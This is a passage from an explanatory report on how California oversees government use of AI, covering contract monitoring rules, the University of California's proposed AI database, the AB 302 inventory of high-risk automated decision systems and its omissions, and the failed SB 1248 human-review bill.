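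The state's written rules require at least as much. Under the California Department of General Services' chapter 2300, contract managers must "continuously monitor, assess, and validate" what a vendor delivers, looking for unfair outcomes, inaccuracies, invented content and bias. They do this with a generative AI expert from their own department. They must also watch for AI the vendor hasn't reported, including changes to AI it reported earlier, and tell the chief information officer about anything they find. These checks could reveal that a vendor has replaced the model behind the assistant partway through a contract.

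The chapter doesn't explain how to do any of this. It sets no sample size, error limit or schedule, so one department could grade 500 answers a quarter while another glanced at a few each year, and both could call it continuous monitoring. The chapter also doesn't provide the staff time or test questions that proper monitoring requires.

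## Telling the public which systems the state uses

In the last of the October 2023 answers, Nonnecke and the contributors asked the state to examine its older machine learning as well as generative AI. Elsewhere they named linear and logistic regression, statistical techniques much older than ChatGPT. They seemed to say that such methods are more relevant to the state's work than generative AI, but the sentence is garbled.

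A logistic regression gives each fact about a person a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the chance that a benefits claim is fraudulent. A department can delay someone's payment because of that probability, but neither chapter 2300 nor the state risk assessment form applies to the model, because it doesn't generate text.

Albert Gehami, the privacy officer for the city of San José, made a similar criticism when the state issued its guidelines in March 2024. He had advised state officials on the contract rules. He told CalMatters that the rules were a net positive, but that some of the most harmful AI is not what people would call generative. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center had reviewed more than $700 million in AI contracts signed by state agencies across the country, and found that roughly half involved fraud detection.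 Amy Tong, who ran the Government Operations Agency, answered that the guidelines weren't weak just because they wouldn't have prevented the wrongful fraud flags. State officials described the guidelines as a first step.

### The University of California's database

Nonnecke's most detailed proposal for telling the public about AI came two years before the governor's order and concerns her university. From August 2020 she co-chaired a working group on the University of California's use of AI with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the university's chief compliance officer, Alexander Bustamante. The final report, by the University of California (2021), credits her with leading the writing, though its recommendations came from a group of 32 people.

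The group wanted each campus to keep a public database of AI tools that pose more than a moderate risk to people's rights, such as those used in hiring, health care, policing or exam proctoring. Each entry would list the developer and the tool's purpose, limits, risks and safeguards. It would also include instructions for contesting a decision and, where possible, the algorithm and its training data.

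Campus councils of faculty, staff and students would decide what to record and help set the risk levels. Employees who started using a tool without going through the purchasing office would have to tell their council, so the database wouldn't depend on contracts alone.

University of California President Michael Drake adopted the recommendations on October 6, 2021, according to the university. The university also announced that it would launch a database, according to EdScoop's *University of California to publish database of how it uses AI*. A systemwide AI Council followed in 2022. Its tasks include guidance on the database, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC AI Council*. At least one campus, UC Davis, convened its own council in May 2024.

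The University of California's systemwide AI Council began by asking employees what AI they used. Its *Report of the Subcommittee on Transparency* (2024) describes a survey with 264 responses, half of them from units using AI. The subcommittee identified 57 entries that might have a high impact on people or on the university's resources, though some looked less serious after interviews. It also thought that fear of disclosure under the state's public records law had probably discouraged replies. This is a problem for anyone designing a public database, because promising to publish can make people less willing to report.

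Five years after Drake's decision, the University of California doesn't appear to have a systemwide public database. Its *AI Governance and Transparency* page includes the group's principles and the survey report, and its *Tools and Resources* include a 2025 risk assessment guide but no database. Its *AI Communities* page still describes documenting risky tools as an aim.

CITRIS reports in the undated *AI that's fair, reliable, safe* that it also co-hosted a spring briefing at the State Capitol on accountability in government use of AI.

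### What California's inventory covers

Newsom signed AB 302 on October 13, 2023, the day the survey answers were due. The law ordered an inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems, so California had already committed to part of what the contributors wanted when they asked the state to look beyond generative AI.

The law's definition of a high-risk system, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11546.45.5*, covers many kinds of technology. Software that assists or replaces human judgment in decisions that seriously affect people can qualify if it uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. A logistic regression that scores benefit claims would qualify, but a spam filter, calculator or plain database would not.

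For each system, the inventory must describe the decision it is used for, the alternatives to using it, any research on how well it works, the personal data it uses and any safeguards. Agencies must also report systems they have only proposed. The law exempts the courts, the Legislature and the University of California, so it doesn't cover the campuses Nonnecke's group had studied.

The California Department of Technology emailed 204 state bodies for the first inventory, and 198 replied. None reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), which also gives fraud detection as an example of what automated decision systems do well.

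For the second inventory the department surveyed 182 bodies and interviewed those that reported something. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), released in June, lists six systems in use:

| System | State body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores needs such as drug treatment, partly from a 74-question interview, and recommends a rehabilitation plan |
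| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Grades the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release, using criminal record, age and gender |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
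| Turnitin AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development Department | Sorts unemployment claims into high, medium and low risk |

The department doesn't describe any of the six as generative AI. The two generative systems in the inventory weren't in regular use. One, still in development, checks whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children. A California State University campus dropped the other, a customized chatbot for screening job applicants, in October 2025. An inventory limited to generative systems in use would therefore have been empty, which strongly supports the contributors' closing advice.

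Some of the six were in use well before the state reported having none. The corrections department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*. The Employment Development Department used Thomson Reuters tools in the 2020 benefits case, but in 2025 it refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used that algorithm. The inventory gives no start dates for the six, so a reader can't tell whether the department's current system is the one it used in 2020.

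The entries do contain information a prisoner or student could use. Someone with the highest score on the static risk assessment can't join certain community reentry programs. The corrections department can't change an automated score, so that person has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. California State University acknowledges that outside studies found that Turnitin's detector wrongly flagged human writing, especially writing by non-native English speakers.

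But none of the entries gives an error rate, and neither the Proctorio nor the Turnitin entry lists an audit for bias. Proctorio uses face and gaze detection. Nonnecke's working group had warned in 2021 that facial recognition in proctoring tools could be racially biased, and that such tools can mistake behavior related to a disability for cheating.

### Why the first count was zero

Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that the Department of Technology knew only what other departments reported. He said that even when it had a contract on file, it didn't know whether or how a department was using the system. He left it to each department to interpret the law.

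Victoria Copeland, a research fellow at UCLA, and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology requested the data behind the first inventory. In a July 2026 CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*, they write that they received one spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency and found no sign that the Department of Technology had inquired further.

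The department attributes the longer second list to a more thorough review, including meetings with agencies. That can only be part of the explanation, because it interviewed agencies that had already reported a system and didn't ask the same questions of those that had answered "no". Clearer instructions or the bad publicity may have led the corrections department to change its answer.

The interviews also led six agencies to withdraw seven systems from the list. Most of the withdrawals look sensible, since two of the systems were for traffic research and one was a cybersecurity tool. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge. The department said the system only compiled data, which the law excludes. But the law expressly covers data analytics and statistical modeling, and the department's explanation is too short for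 an outsider to tell which description fits.

Much of the disagreement is over what "assist or replace" means. A department might argue that a risk score isn't really part of the decision if an employee also considers many other facts. The Department of Technology allows for this reading when it asks, in one of its review questions, whether staff used the output for an immediate decision or as part of a more comprehensive review.

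The broader reading fits the law better. An employee who weighs a score alongside other evidence is still assisted by it, and the law mentions scores. Deirdre Mulligan, the Berkeley professor whose work legislative staff had cited on AB 13, told CalMatters that the first result was surprising because tools that assign risk scores are so common. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of software that recommends approving or denying benefits, and counts it as high risk when employees rely on the recommendation. But the department tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to ask their own lawyers.

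Legislative staff had also given reason to doubt the reported count of zero when they estimated that assessing algorithms under a similar 2024 bill would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat couldn't fully explain the mismatch, but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. That explanation works only if those systems were very early ideas, since AB 302 also covers proposed systems.

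### What the public still can't see

KPBS reported that the second inventory omits several generative AI projects. One helps with business tax questions, another supports state employees who work on homelessness, and a third is Poppy, an assistant that state workers can use to draft documents and research policy. Poppy runs on language models including Anthropic's Claude. Sixty-seven departments gave input during its pilot, and the state planned to start a statewide rollout in July 2026. The inventory also omits California State University's contract for a version of ChatGPT.

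Leaving out Poppy may be justified. An assistant that drafts a memo doesn't score anyone, so it can fall outside AB 302 even if hundreds of offices use it. But a worker could ask it to summarize an applicant's file and recommend a decision, and an inventory based on a tool's official purpose would probably miss that use.

Two other omissions are harder to defend. Copeland and Glaberson name an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians, and a model that predicts the risk level of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes. Both seem to affect access to health care, one of the areas the law lists.

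The state has a separate list of high-risk generative AI, which Newsom ordered in 2023. CalMatters requested a copy, and the Department of Technology refused. Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer, said releasing it would be an unnecessary security risk.

It is less clear whether the public can obtain a completed state risk assessment form. The form is marked confidential, but that marking alone may not determine what the state must release. The California Department of Technology generally treats submissions to the inventory survey, a separate document, as confidential, but says it must release whatever the law doesn't protect in response to a valid records request. If the same applies to the risk assessment form, the state might have to release parts of a completed form, with the security details removed.

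For now, the public may learn that an assessment exists but not what it contains. For example, the inventory records that the cannabis department assessed its packaging tool and that the Department of Technology reviewed the assessment, but it doesn't give the risk grade or the reasons for it.

### Whether an inventory can work

Copeland and Glaberson think laws like AB 302 are bound to fail because agencies report on themselves, nobody verifies the answers, and an agency that leaves something out faces no penalty. They compare AB 302 with a New York law on police surveillance technology, which the city's police have evaded through loopholes and vague descriptions. They also argue that a disclosure law accepts that agencies may use these systems, then builds a bureaucracy around them that makes them harder to remove.

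Caroline Siegel Singh had offered a more hopeful explanation that February in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (2026), blaming the first inventory's failure on how the state carried it out. The federal government has published AI inventories since 2021, with written guidance for agencies. Many agencies left things out at first, but the government kept updating the lists. Siegel Singh wanted states to hire technical staff who could make such laws work, and suggested fellowships as a cheaper way to bring in experts.

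The second inventory gives her some support, since a little more effort raised the count from zero systems to six. The Department of Technology could go further by comparing the answers with purchasing records and questioning any agency that bought a scoring tool but reported nothing. A contract doesn't prove that anyone uses the tool, as Porat said, but it is a good reason to ask. Technical staff could then look at what the software does.

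None of that answers the deeper objection, which is that a complete and accurate inventory could list a harmful system every year without anyone having to fix it or turn it off. But an inventory can show legislators, reporters and the people affected where to look, which matters because it's difficult to challenge a parole score without knowing it exists. Copeland and Glaberson seem to undervalue this benefit.

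Apart from the argument for covering all AI, the episode best supports the contributors' request that people outside an agency help grade its risks. The corrections department decided on its own that software used to plan prisoners' rehabilitation wasn't high risk. The contributors had also asked the state to consider funding better tests of AI systems, which might supply the missing error rates but wouldn't uncover a system nobody had reported. The university's experience suggests that adopting the idea of a public database is much easier than maintaining one.

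### SB 1248 and human review

In February 2026 state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1248, which went beyond disclosure. It would have barred state agencies from denying a benefit or professional license solely because of an automated system's output, unless another law expressly allowed it. A person would have had to review any output pointing toward a denial before the agency acted, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *State agencies* (2026). Agencies would also have had to monitor for bias and check samples of the output for accuracy.

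Agencies could still have used software to check whether an application met minimum requirements. Cabaldon wanted them to approve simple cases faster, so that staff had more time for difficult ones. Families were waiting weeks or months for food assistance and health coverage.

The labor groups AFSCME California, SEIU California and the California Federation of Labor Unions opposed the bill. They wanted workers to be "in command" of these systems, not just "in the loop", and objected that the bill required human review only for denials when other decisions matter just as much. They also thought it was too vague about what a proper review involves. They feared that employees would lose their jobs, be monitored more closely, and be blamed for systems they hadn't chosen and couldn't audit.

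The complaint about vagueness is strong. The Employment Development Department already reports that a person reviews all of its fraud system's output, so the review rule might have changed little there. An employee who spends ten seconds agreeing with a fraud flag has, in some sense, reviewed it. Committee staff also asked what would count as adequate verification, and noted that the bill named no agency to enforce it.

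SEIU also worried that the bill would interfere with state workers' contract talks that were about to begin. Cabaldon said he did not intend this, and warned that agencies would keep adopting these systems without legislative oversight if the bill failed, as Melhado reported in *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails for agencies' AI*. The bill passed two Senate committees with no votes against it, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on May 14, 2026, and it went no further, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026).

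The Department of Technology's duty to report the inventory to the Legislature is also temporary and ends on January 1, 2029. Another Cabaldon bill, SB 719, would have extended the inventory until 2032, but by the time it became law in June 2026 it dealt with access to internet-connected cars instead, according to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026).
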